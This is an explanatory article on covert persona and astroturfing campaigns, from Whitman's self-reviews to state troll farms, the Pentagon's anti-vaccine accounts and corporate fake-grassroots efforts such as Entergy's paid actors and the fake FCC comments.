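# Covert influence campaigns run through online personas, and the line between pseudonymous marketing and unlawful deception

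## What is a covert persona campaign?

A covert persona campaign is an organised attempt by a hidden sponsor to influence what people believe, buy or vote for by speaking through invented or borrowed identities. The sponsor may be a company, an industry lobby, a candidate or a government, but the audience sees, for example, a satisfied customer or a citizens' association.

Many practices that resemble covert persona campaigns are ordinary and lawful. Novelists publish under pen names, and lobbyists openly urge voters to write to their representatives. Distinguishing these practices from deception requires a few terms that journalists and scholars often use loosely. The best known is astroturfing. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) collected 2,120 academic articles that mention it. Only 41 had the word in the title and dealt solely with astroturfing, and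 the literature had no settled definition.

### Pseudonyms, personas and sock puppets

A pseudonym is a name someone uses in place of their legal name, as the novelist who publishes as Elena Ferrante does. Using one does not by itself misstate who pays the writer or how many people are speaking.

A persona is an online identity with an invented or borrowed name, history or face, which somebody uses to speak to an audience. In its September threat report, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, described an Instagram profile of "Ani, 25, Berlin", who offered honest opinions about Armenia. Meta judged that Ani was probably AI-generated and attributed the network behind the profile to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Ani's age, city and apparent stake in Armenian politics mattered more than her name, because they might lead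 Armenians living in Germany to trust her.

A sock puppet is an account that its operator presents as a separate, independent person. Someone who posts about gardening under one name and about tax under another has two pseudonyms. The second account becomes a sock puppet if its operator uses it to agree with the first as though it belonged to someone else.

Authors did something similar long before the internet. In 1855 Walt Whitman placed anonymous reviews of his own *Leaves of Grass* in three periodicals. One review began "An American bard at last!" William Swinton of the New York Times recognised that Whitman had written all three when he reviewed the next edition. According to the Walt Whitman Archive's *Self-Reviews of the 1855 Leaves, Whitman's Anonymous*, Whitman was unabashed and reprinted Swinton's exposé alongside the reviews in a publicity packet for the 1860 edition.

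In 2004 a software fault on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the names of people who had reviewed books anonymously. The Irish Times' *Self-praise gets writers in a tangle on the Net* reports that the novelist John Rechy had praised his own latest book as "A Reader from Chicago". Dave Eggers had praised a friend's novel as "A Reader from St Louis, MO". The two reviews look alike, but Rechy invented an admirer, while Eggers was a real reader other than the author who didn't disclose their friendship.

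### Astroturfing and front groups

Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The name is a pun on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and "grass roots", the American term for political support that starts with ordinary citizens. Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, usually gets credit for the pun. In August 1985 the Washington Post quoted him calling the large number of cards and letters his office had received "generated mail" and saying that a Texan could tell "the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf".

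Accounts differ on who generated the mail. Alloing and colleagues link Bentsen's remark to opponents of an alcohol tax, though they leave open whether the story is accurate. Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* reproduces the dictionary entry that quotes the Post, which attributed the mail to opponents of "the insurance provisions". The alcohol story dates from April 1986, when Bentsen made the same joke about newspaper coupons from the Distilled Spirits Council, so insurance is the better supported answer for 1985. The mail was probably part of a fight over tax breaks for employee benefits. Time's *Peddling Influence* reported that life insurers in that fight ran a direct-mail campaign that brought Congress 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards.

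This was a mild case by present standards. A preprinted card is plainly part of an organised campaign, and the voter who posts it may agree with every word. The senders were also real people with their own views. Bentsen reported that his office received 190 of the liquor coupons and that the senders had altered a third of them to support the tax increase.

Senator Carl Levin, in the Congressional Record (1994), spoke of "rent-a-firestorm" campaigns by paid lobbyists, which some people called astroturf lobbying. The entry for *astroturfing* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, dates the term's spread among hackers to early 1998, after the discovery that Microsoft had tried to manufacture public support against a federal antitrust case. The entry also records a looser sense, in which people accuse anyone who posts under an assumed name of astroturfing. That usage confuses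 having a pseudonym with having a sponsor, since an unpaid enthusiast who defends Microsoft under a nickname has no sponsor.

A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor funds or directs it. Alloing and colleagues give the example of Friends of Glass, which describes itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass packaging. Real citizens sign up, but a public relations agency runs it for the makers of glass bottles, and the group's website and Facebook page do not spell this out.

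### Influence operations and influence-for-hire

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion or decisions, and it is covert when its organisers hide the true source. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint study by OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown, uses the term only for covert or deceptive operations, regardless of who runs them or whether the message is true. Operators may want to persuade people, rouse those who already agree with them, or draw attention away from an unwelcome story. The network behind Ani was an influence operation in this narrower sense. ANO Dialog used 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Facebook Pages and 13 Instagram accounts to try to boost one party before Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026.

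An organisation can run open and hidden channels at the same time. Tech Policy Press' *old meets new in online influence* cites RT, an openly state-backed Russian broadcaster that the US government also accused of covert influence work. The term "covert" therefore fits a particular account or message better than a whole organisation.

Influence-for-hire is covert influence sold as a commercial service. Meta's report describes a network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts that originated in Israel and addressed audiences in eight countries, including France and Togo. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and political activists. Meta concluded that the operators probably worked for several clients, which would explain why the network used the same methods for unrelated causes.

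Sellers range from content farms to expensive public relations agencies, according to Open Forum's *Influence for hire in the Asia-Pacific*. The article cites Oxford Internet Institute counts of states working with such firms, which rose from nine instances in 2016–17 to 21 in 2017–18 and 48 in 2019–20. Some of that rise may come from researchers looking harder. The Strategist's *Influence for hire* gives an economic explanation, which is that the trade will grow as long as there are buyers and cheap digital labour.

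### What a campaign can misstate

A campaign can mislead its audience about who is speaking, who is paying for or directing the speech, how many independent people hold the view, and whether the content is true. It can mislead them about one of these and still be truthful about the others.

A pen name on a novel hides only who is speaking. *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a different practice, in which a lobbyist drafts an angry letter and finds a willing local to place it in the hometown newspaper. One person signs the letter with their real name and may well agree with it, but readers do not learn who wrote it or why. In the newspaper's other example, lobbyists send young Washington staffers to Iowa or Oregon to wave placards at public meetings. The staffers show their own faces but mislead the meeting about how many local people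 care.

Alloing and colleagues discuss a case that is nearly the reverse of the lobbyist's letter. Tweets that purported to come from Amazon employees supported the company's campaign against unionisation. Readers could easily identify the sponsor but could not be sure that the speakers were really workers. The researchers place such cases on two scales, one for how openly the sponsor acts and one for how genuine the participating public is. Neither scale measures truth, and Alloing and colleagues point out that a politician who spreads a falsehood under their own name is not astroturfing.

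| Case | Who is speaking | Who pays or directs | How many people | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel under a pen name | Hidden | Accurate | Accurate | Fiction |
| Local signs a lobbyist's letter | Accurate | Hidden | Accurate | May be true |
| Staffers pose as a local crowd | Accurate | Hidden | Overstated | May be true |
| Tweets in the name of Amazon workers | False | Clear | Overstated | Amazon's own case |
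| Politician lies under own name | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | False |

A campaign can be deceptive even when the content it promotes is true. One ANO Dialog network that Meta removed promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to Americans. The network concealed who wanted Americans to read them. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, writes that commercial campaigns also deceive by hiding who pays, even though their claims may be true. Meta's rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour are likewise based on the use of false identities, regardless of what the accounts post.

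The separation has a limit, which matters most for reviews. When a persona writes "I have used this for a month", the speaker's experience is part of the content, so the sentence is false if no such speaker exists, however good the product. In 2014 the Canadian telecommunications company Bell encouraged its employees to review its apps in Apple's and Google's online stores. Alloing and colleagues found that the reviews described made-up experiences, so the employees misled shoppers about their experience with the apps as well as about who employed them.

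### From sponsor to audience

Whitman was sponsor, writer and reviewer at once. In larger campaigns, a sponsor pays a contractor, whose staff address the audience through personas.

*Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest inside description of this chain, based on interviews with 22 people who had paid roles in covert campaigning around the 2022 Philippine elections. Eight were leads (strategists, coordinators and campaign managers) and 14 were staff. A politician's representative chose a lead, who was either an independent consultant or someone from an outside agency. The lead hired a small team and reported to the representative. The staff wrote posts and ran accounts, and did not deal directly with the client. One manager had started with 50 accounts and described building "a persona and a character" for each. Teams hired extra help, such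 as video editors, job by job.

Staff did not have to share the client's politics. Some teams worked for several candidates at once and lent workers to each other when a campaign needed them. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts in a single country, so the details may not apply elsewhere. But the division of labour does recur in the network that promoted Dmitriev, where ANO Dialog worked with a Russian public relations firm.

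Each extra intermediary puts more distance between the sponsor and the deception. One Philippine strategist told Gaw and colleagues that people set up "make-believe" firms to hide the paper trail and dissolved them afterwards. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, sees a similar advantage for states that buy services from cybercriminals, because it distances them further from the operation and makes their denials more plausible. It also notes that an influence operation, unlike espionage, fails if nobody sees its messages, so the operators hide the source and publicise everything else.

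Software can now do part of the staff's work. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that generates text. An AI agent is a language model set up to take a series of actions, such as posting and replying, with little human direction. In the Israeli network that Meta removed, automated accounts used AI to mass-produce comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. These comments made the main accounts look popular.

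People can become unwitting participants in several ways. A freelancer may know that the work is paid and covert without knowing who the final client is. Meta linked one network in France and Spain to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals seeking to disguise its origin. Recruits to a front group may know even less. A definition from the magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, quoted by the reference site CoalSwarm, treats the recruitment of "uninformed activists" as a sign of astroturf. Journalists can become involved without doing anything, as those who wrote the Reuters and Politico articles did.

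Most unwitting participants, though, come from the audience. The Philippine teams wanted real supporters to take up their material, and sometimes gave them food, money or T-shirts for doing so. One coordinator wanted to give supporters a place in the conversation where they would see "the message, not the trolls". A voter who repeats a persona's post may sincerely believe it, but the next reader can't tell that a paid team wrote it.

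## What have governments done with invented people?

The campaign teams in the Philippines worked for politicians seeking office. Governments have also run persona campaigns, against foreign publics and their own citizens. Four of the best documented were run by South Korea, China, Russia and the United States. All four began before language models could write convincing posts, so people had to write them. These workers' quotas, emails and copied messages later reached courts, journalists and researchers, so outsiders know an unusual amount about the work.

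### South Korea's intelligence agents

In the second half of 2012, agents of South Korea's National Intelligence Service posed on Twitter as ordinary citizens and promoted Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate for president, who won that December. Prosecutors counted more than 1.2 million messages, according to the New York Times, as cited in Techdirt's *South Korean Spy Agency Allegedly Tried To Influence Presidential Vote* (2013). Members of the main opposition party began to expose the operation about a week before the vote, when they tracked one of the agents to a flat in Seoul.

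The criminal case that followed produced a list of the agents' accounts. Researchers seldom have such a list, so they usually have to infer from behaviour which accounts are fake, with no way to check. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) used the list in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* to compare known agents with ordinary Korean users of the same period. They worked from 1,008 accounts, according to the University of Manchester's *How to rig an election*.

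Many of the accounts looked unremarkable individually, but sets of them posted or reposted the same text at almost the same time. Keller and colleagues also found that the accounts fell into four groups according to the days on which they tweeted, which would be unlikely if a thousand citizens had each decided for themselves when to post.

Schoch attributes the pattern to the principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates a job cannot fully control how the other person does it. The organiser wanted each account to read like a separate voter, but an agent with several accounts to fill could save time by pasting the same message into all of them. Real supporters have no such temptation, since nobody checks whether they have posted.

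### China's government-written comments

Chinese internet users call suspected government commenters the "50 cent party", after the half-yuan that the state supposedly pays for each comment. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found systematic evidence contradicting the assumption of most academics and journalists that these commenters argue fiercely for the government's side. They pointed out that almost nobody had systematic evidence for that assumption.

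Their evidence came from emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014, sent to and from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. Government workers had emailed the office to claim credit for comments they had posted, often pasting in the text. The researchers extracted more than 43,000 posts from these emails. Nearly all the writers worked for government offices and posted as an extra duty, and the researchers found no sign in the emails that anyone received 50 cents for it.

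King and colleagues estimated the national figure by measuring how much Zhanggong's workers posted and assuming that other districts behaved similarly. The result was about 448 million posts a year. Roughly half would have appeared on government websites and the rest on commercial platforms, where they would have made up about one post in 178. Because the estimate depends heavily on one district, the researchers ran a partial check. They looked for writers with similar habits elsewhere in China and sent them private messages asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". More than half of those who replied said yes, about the same rate as among writers already identified from the emails.

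The team sorted the posts by content and found that most were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs and praise for the country's progress. Almost none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The posts came in bursts, including one after riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013 and another after an explosion at a railway station in Ürümqi in 2014.

The researchers concluded that the aim was to change the subject. A government commenter who argues about a riot keeps people talking about it and may provoke others to join in, whereas a few thousand cheerful remarks about Martyrs' Day give them something else to read. Powell (2016), in *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds*, describes the effect as imitating a "viral" outburst. The researchers' conclusion fits earlier work by the same three people, who found that Chinese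 censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but deleted posts that might bring people on to the streets.

Chinese social media users seem to have suspected the wrong people of posting for the government. According to the abstract of *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, the posts they openly accused of being government work were overwhelmingly argumentative, while the leaked government posts were not. Some of the accused were presumably patriots who meant what they wrote. The real government posts gave readers little to object to, since a tribute to a martyr need not contain a false statement, but they misled people about who was speaking and how many citizens felt that way.

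### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid its employees to post under false identities. Yevgeniy Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts and links to the Wagner mercenary group, funded and directed it. *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, a 2019 report by the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, draws on former employees' accounts of the company. In 2015 about 400 people worked there in 12-hour shifts, in nearly 40 rooms, while managers watched them on closed-circuit television and worried about page views. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts each shift.

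Each morning the staff received "technical tasks", which set out a news item, some background and the conclusion commenters should reach. Between these tasks, they wrote about cakes or music they liked. One employee earned about 45,000 roubles a month (roughly $700), and those who wrote in English could earn 65,000. The agency penalised anyone who missed a quota or copied old posts. Its managers had evidently already had trouble with copying, which later exposed the Korean agents.

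A US indictment is the source of the $1.25 million monthly budget often attributed to the Internet Research Agency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributes that budget to the agency in its findings, but elsewhere to Project Lakhta, a larger set of operations that included the agency. Project Lakhta also addressed audiences in Russia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. The agency's American department, which its staff called the "translator project", had just over 80 employees in July 2016.

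They prepared carefully. In 2014 two employees bought cameras and disposable phones, planned how to leave quickly if they had to, and travelled through nine US states to gather intelligence. Another operative, posing as an American, learned from a grassroots group in Texas that activists should focus on "purple states" such as Colorado and Florida, where either party might win. Managers matched shifts to US time zones and handed out lists of US holidays.

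The resulting personas took months to build. "Army of Jesus", a Facebook page with more than 216,000 followers, posted devotional messages almost every day in late October 2016. On 1 November it claimed that Hillary Clinton had approved the removal of God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional posts. On Twitter, an invented woman named Jenn Abrams gained over 80,000 followers with opinions on subjects from segregation to political correctness, and more than 40 American journalists cited her. Another account, @TEN_GOP, passed for the Republican Party of Tennessee. The party asked Twitter three times to remove it. By the time Twitter did, the account had more than 150,000 followers, while the party's real account had 13,400.

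Only about 7 per cent of the agency's Facebook posts and 6 per cent of its tweets named Clinton or Donald Trump. The committee warns against using these figures to measure the agency's interest in the election, because the staff used harmless posts to build an audience for each persona. Race was the most common subject, and two thirds of the Facebook advertisements contained a term related to it. The staff ran personas on both the left and the right, and John Kelly, a social media analyst who advised the committee, found that they had used one computer to register and run personas of both kinds.

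The agency's staff also posted in volume, with over 61,500 posts on Facebook and 116,000 on Instagram. The committee's report gives two totals for Twitter, 10.4 million tweets in one place and nearly 8.5 million in another. More than half of the tweets were in Russian.

The agency stood out for getting real people to turn up at events. In the spring of 2015 its operatives advertised free hot dogs in New York to see whether Americans would come, and some did. Facebook later identified at least 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted, which about 62,500 users said they would attend. Many probably stayed at home, but The Hill's *Mueller identified ‘dozens’ of US rallies organized by Russian troll farm* describes a march in New York that drew thousands. The Daily Beast's *Russian Trolls Had More Boots on the Ground Than We Knew* dates the first rally to November 2015.

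The best-known case took place in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. "Heart of Texas", a page with over 250,000 followers run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, called a protest against Islam outside the Islamic Da'wah Center. Another of the agency's pages, "United Muslims of America", called its followers to the same place at the same time to "Save Islamic Knowledge". The advertising cost $200, and neither advertisement mentioned the other event. The two crowds shouted at each other while local news crews filmed them.

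Elsewhere the agency paid people directly. It gave one black activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park, and it paid participants in Florida to portray Clinton in a cage on the back of a truck. RBC, a Russian business outlet, estimated that about $80,000 went to support 100 American activists. These people acted on their own convictions and did not know who was behind the requests. In a summary reprinted by the U.S. Congress (2023), special counsel Robert Mueller found no evidence that any American had conspired with the agency.

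None of this was very secret. Russian hackers leaked the agency's internal documents in June 2014, and former employees talked to newspapers in 2015. Facebook gave its first specific public warning only in September 2017, ten months after the election, when it announced about 470 linked accounts and pages. US prosecutors indicted the agency in February 2018.

### The Pentagon's personas

In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They passed the data to Graphika, a social network analysis company, and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their joint report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), calls what they found the most extensive covert pro-Western activity that open-source researchers had yet examined. The Twitter data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets, although some belonged to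 an openly American messaging programme. The Meta data, which covered only covert activity, included 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages and 26 Instagram accounts.

The operators relied on sham news outlets. In Central Asia, ten of their accounts posed as independent media, with invented people as administrators. One outlet, Intergazeta, used a doctored photograph of the Puerto Rican actor Valeria Menendez as its contact person's portrait. It also copied reports from the BBC's Russian service and translated English articles into Russian word for word, so they did not read like a native speaker's work. Another outlet published a US embassy news bulletin as its own reporting. Several groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which suggests they used scheduling software.

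Few people paid attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes, and about four in five of the covert accounts had 1,000 followers or fewer. One of the two videos that went viral was a nonpolitical clip of an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military.

Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not name a sponsor. Twitter listed the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta confirmed to The Record (2022) that its network had originated in the United States. In June 2024, a Reuters investigation, also published by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), showed that the Pentagon had sponsored at least some of the accounts. A senior defence official told Reuters that the Stanford researchers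 had flagged some of the accounts the Pentagon was already reviewing.

Reuters found that from the spring of 2020, soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, ran accounts that impersonated Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. It identified at least 300 such accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020 and used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". According to one post, Chinese protective equipment and vaccines were fake, but "the Coronavirus is real". When targeting Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, the operators played on the fear that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, whose vaccine was the first to reach the Philippines, said that it used no pork materials.

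At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time for such an operation. Before 2019 their objection might have stopped it, because the military needed an embassy's approval for psychological operations in peacetime. That year Mark Esper, then defence secretary, issued a secret order letting commanders bypass the diplomats when the adversary was China or Russia. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook's staff had easily spotted the accounts. The military asked the company to leave them up, saying it used many of them against terrorism, and promised to stop posting about Covid-19, but it did not stop. The Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, and some still appeared that April.

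Nobody knows how much harm this did. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, one of the worst rates in the region. But many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine, and many distrusted China. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them, according to TimesLIVE's text.

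### Staff, contractors and shortcuts

| Country | Who did the posting | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Intelligence agents | Volume, with the same text on many accounts |
| China | Employees of local government offices | Volume, in timed bursts of praise |
| Russia | Employees of a private company | Slow personas, with volume in support |
| United States | Soldiers and contractors | Sham news outlets, and accounts built around a slogan |

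Governments' methods depended largely on what they wanted from their audience. Anyone can post comments to bury news of a riot, so the Zhanggong office didn't need a developed persona like Jenn Abrams. People need a reason to trust a page before they will turn up at an event it organizes, and "Heart of Texas" had spent months giving Texans one before it invited them to gather outside an Islamic centre. The volume figures can't be used to rank the countries, because the Chinese figure is a national estimate for one year and the Korean figure is a prosecutor's count of a single campaign.

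Governments also struggled to carry out the deception well, whether they used their own staff or contractors. In its audit, the Pentagon blamed its main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for careless efforts to hide the accounts' origin, and blamed officers for supervising the contractors too loosely. But closer supervision creates records, and the Zhanggong workers' reports to their superiors became the best evidence of what the Chinese government was doing.

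### How governments have defended the practice

Three of the four governments, or institutions close to them, have offered a defence. According to a New York Times report discussed by Techdirt, South Korea's spy agency said its messages were normal psychological warfare against North Korea, and that agents had to defend the South's policies because the North criticised them online. That might excuse replies to North Korea, but it does not explain messages supporting one candidate in a South Korean election. In 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for the agency's former director, Won Sei-hoon.

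The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded to an early version of the research with an editorial, which King and colleagues examine in their article. The editorial did not dispute the main finding and maintained that Chinese society broadly accepts the need for "public opinion guidance". Vladimir Putin, by contrast, denied all knowledge of Prigozhin's operation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged his denial to be false.

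The Pentagon's defence resembles the Korean one. A spokesperson told Reuters that the military uses social media to counter "malign influence attacks" on the United States and its allies, and added that China had falsely blamed Americans for spreading Covid-19. The claim about China is accurate. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested without evidence that a US service member had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Chinese operatives used fake accounts to spread a similar story. But telling Filipinos that their vaccine was fake did not correct a lie about where the virus came from. A senior officer who took part described the motive more candidly: "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

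The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) reported that the Philippine health department asked for an investigation after the story broke. By then the Pentagon had withdrawn parts of Esper's order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations. The programme continues, and in February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to keep providing the military with clandestine influence services.

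## What have companies and lobbyists done with fake grassroots support?

Companies turn to covert campaigns when a regulator, a court or a city council is about to decide something worth a lot of money to them. Unlike the Pentagon in the Philippines, they usually have some people who already agree with them. Some companies' agents only write letters for real supporters to sign, while others invent supporters.

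### Microsoft's letter writers

In 1998 Microsoft was fighting a Justice Department suit over its bundling of a web browser with Windows, and several states were considering their own suits. Edelman, a large public relations firm, planned a campaign to show those states a groundswell of local support for Microsoft. Reporters obtained the planning documents, and the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Plans Stealth Media Blitz* describes how Edelman recruited firms in 12 states to place opinion pieces and letters to the editor. Under the plan, Microsoft would pay freelancers to write the opinion pieces, and the local firms would present them as spontaneous.

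A Microsoft spokesman first told the newspaper that he was unaware of such a plan, although his name appeared throughout the documents. Later that day he called it a proposal that the company was not acting on. Other sources said Edelman had presented it to the local firms as "a done deal". This discovery probably spread the term "astroturfing" among programmers.

By 2001 a federal judge had found that Microsoft broke antitrust law. Two groups that received money from the company were organizing letters from citizens to state attorneys general in its support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists Tied to Microsoft Wrote Citizens’ Letters* (2001). Citizens Against Government Waste distributed letters that were identical except for the signature. Americans for Technology Leadership, which would not say how much Microsoft gave it, had callers tell people they were conducting a poll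 about the case. Anyone who supported Microsoft then received a letter to sign, with stamped envelopes addressed to their state's attorney general, President Bush and their members of Congress.

These letters came on personalised stationery and differed in wording, colour and typeface, because officials give less weight to preprinted mail. Officials still noticed similarities. Four letters to Iowa's attorney general shared a sentence calling competition and innovation the "twin hallmarks" of the industry. Jim Prendergast, the group's director, first told reporters that callers had given people only "a few bullet points". When the reporters asked why the phrases matched, he conceded that his group had written the letters and called this "fairly common practice".

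The campaign became notorious for letters from dead people. In Utah, two of the letters from Citizens Against Government Waste had the typed names of people who had died, apparently because the group had used an old mailing list. The group had not forged anyone's signature. Relatives had crossed out the names and signed for themselves, and the Deseret News reported that they had added a note agreeing with the dead person's opinion.

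Ric Cantrell, who handled community relations for Utah's attorney general, told the Los Angeles Times that the letters were an "obvious corporate attempt to manipulate citizen input", but he told the Deseret News that they were not sleazy and that people were just doing what they could to influence their government. Both descriptions are fair. Utah received about 400 letters, and Cantrell said they had not moved the attorney general's opinion "one inch".

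### Paying to find people who agree

For his book *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used interviews, surveys and public records to study the consultants who run such campaigns. He found that much of their work is locating people who already agree with the client and making it easy for them to act. This is practical, because supporters with a real stake in a decision can answer an official's questions about it, and fake supporters can embarrass the client if discovered. Walker concluded that deceptive campaigns often fail. He was also concerned about honest ones, because consultants look for people who are likely to take part in politics, and officials already hear more from such people than from everyone else.

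Some of this evidence comes from the consultants, who have an interest in describing their work favourably, and no study can include fake campaigns that nobody detected. But the Microsoft letters fit Walker's account, because the callers screened people by opinion. Nancy Brown of Minnesota, one of the people called, said she disagreed with Microsoft's position.

Who sponsors a campaign still matters even when the people who join it agree with its message. When Minnesota's attorney general, Mike Hatch, wrote back to people who had sent him the identical letters, some sent handwritten apologies. "I sure was misled," one wrote. Finding willing people also costs money. A political consultant told the Los Angeles Times in 2001 that firms typically charged $25 to $75 for each letter from an ordinary citizen.

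### Wal-Mart's travelling bloggers

Edelman was also Wal-Mart's public relations firm in 2006, when a blog called *Wal-Marting Across America* began to follow a couple identified only as Jim and Laura. They drove a motorhome from Las Vegas to Georgia, spent nights in Wal-Mart car parks and wrote about the cheerful employees they met. The couple and the journey were real, but the blog did not tell readers that Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group Edelman had organised with the retailer's money, was paying for the motorhome, the fuel and the writing.

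BusinessWeek identified the couple that October as Laura St. Claire, a freelance writer, and Jim Thresher, a Washington Post photographer. St. Claire said the trip had been her own idea. She had asked her brother, who worked at Edelman, whether they could park at the stores, and the group then offered to sponsor them. Even if she meant everything she wrote, readers would have wanted to know that someone who kept meeting happy employees was travelling at the employer's expense. American rules on endorsements treat such a payment as a material connection.

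On 16 October Richard Edelman, the firm's chief executive, apologised on his blog for failing to be open about who the bloggers were, and said the fault was his firm's, not Wal-Mart's. The firm belonged to a marketing association whose ethics code required honesty about sponsorship. The firm soon admitted that its employees had written two other blogs in support of Wal-Mart.

### The chief executive as an outside investor

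John Mackey, co-founder and chief executive of the supermarket chain Whole Foods, wrote his own posts rather than using an agency. From about 1999 to 2006 he posted on Yahoo's financial message boards as "Rahodeb", an anagram of his wife's name, Deborah. He praised Whole Foods, once complimented his own haircut, and disparaged a smaller rival, Wild Oats. In 2007 Whole Foods agreed to buy Wild Oats. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sued to stop the purchase and revealed the alias in a court filing that July.

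Most people on those boards used pseudonyms, and Mackey said that he had posted for fun. This is a weak defence because other investors took Rahodeb for one of themselves, when he ran the company under discussion and had a personal interest in its share price. His remarks about Wild Oats look even worse because investors' low opinion of a company can make it cheaper to buy, although nobody showed that he posted for that purpose.

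The US Securities and Exchange Commission opened an inquiry and closed it in the spring of 2008 without recommending any action against Mackey or the company. It did not explain why, and its decision did not establish that the posts were lawful. Mackey kept his job, but during the inquiry Whole Foods barred its senior executives from posting about the company on outside forums.

### Hired supporters in New Orleans

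Mackey posed as an independent investor, but his admiration for Whole Foods was real. In New Orleans, contractors paid dozens of people to support a power plant, whether or not they wanted it. Entergy New Orleans, the city's electricity company, needed city council approval for a $210 million gas plant in the east of the city. At council hearings in October 2017 and early 2018, supporters in orange T-shirts filled many of the seats, while opponents complained that officials had shut some of them out.

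Some of the supporters were professional actors paid $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prepared speech, according to The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018). They had written instructions not to talk to the media or tell anyone about the money, according to *At Power Plant Approval Meeting, Paid Actors Spoke* by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that helped the plant's opponents.

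The Lens, a New Orleans news site, broke the story in May 2018. Entergy first denied any involvement. After an internal investigation, it acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, to bring supporters to the hearings, but said Hawthorn had paid a company called Crowds on Demand without Entergy's knowledge. Entergy also maintained that its own staff had recruited many of the supporters and that these people were sincere, according to an Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews. That may well be true, but councillors could not tell them from the paid actors, so the actors made them less credible.

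How much Entergy knew remains disputed. According to Courthouse News, Entergy said in a lawsuit against Hawthorn that a man had told the council in February 2018 that his friend had been paid to attend. Entergy said it asked Hawthorn about this and received a flat denial. The Lens concluded that documents Entergy gave the council cast doubt on the company's defence. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the council's two independent investigators found that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments, wording that covers carelessness as well as knowledge.

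The New Orleans City Council set the fine at $5 million, which it called the largest single penalty it had ever imposed, in *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy* (2018). The fine was about 2 per cent of the cost of the plant. In 2019 a judge ruled that the council had broken public meeting rules and declared its approval of the plant void. Earthjustice celebrated the ruling as a victory, but the plant still opened in 2020.

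### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular websites. American agencies must consider public comments before they change a regulation, and this proposal drew more than 22 million. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, spent years investigating where they came from, and her office reported in May 2021 that about 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

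The largest share, more than 8.5 million, came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. It ran through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast. James's report did not identify which companies had paid. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, according to WNKY's *NY AG*.

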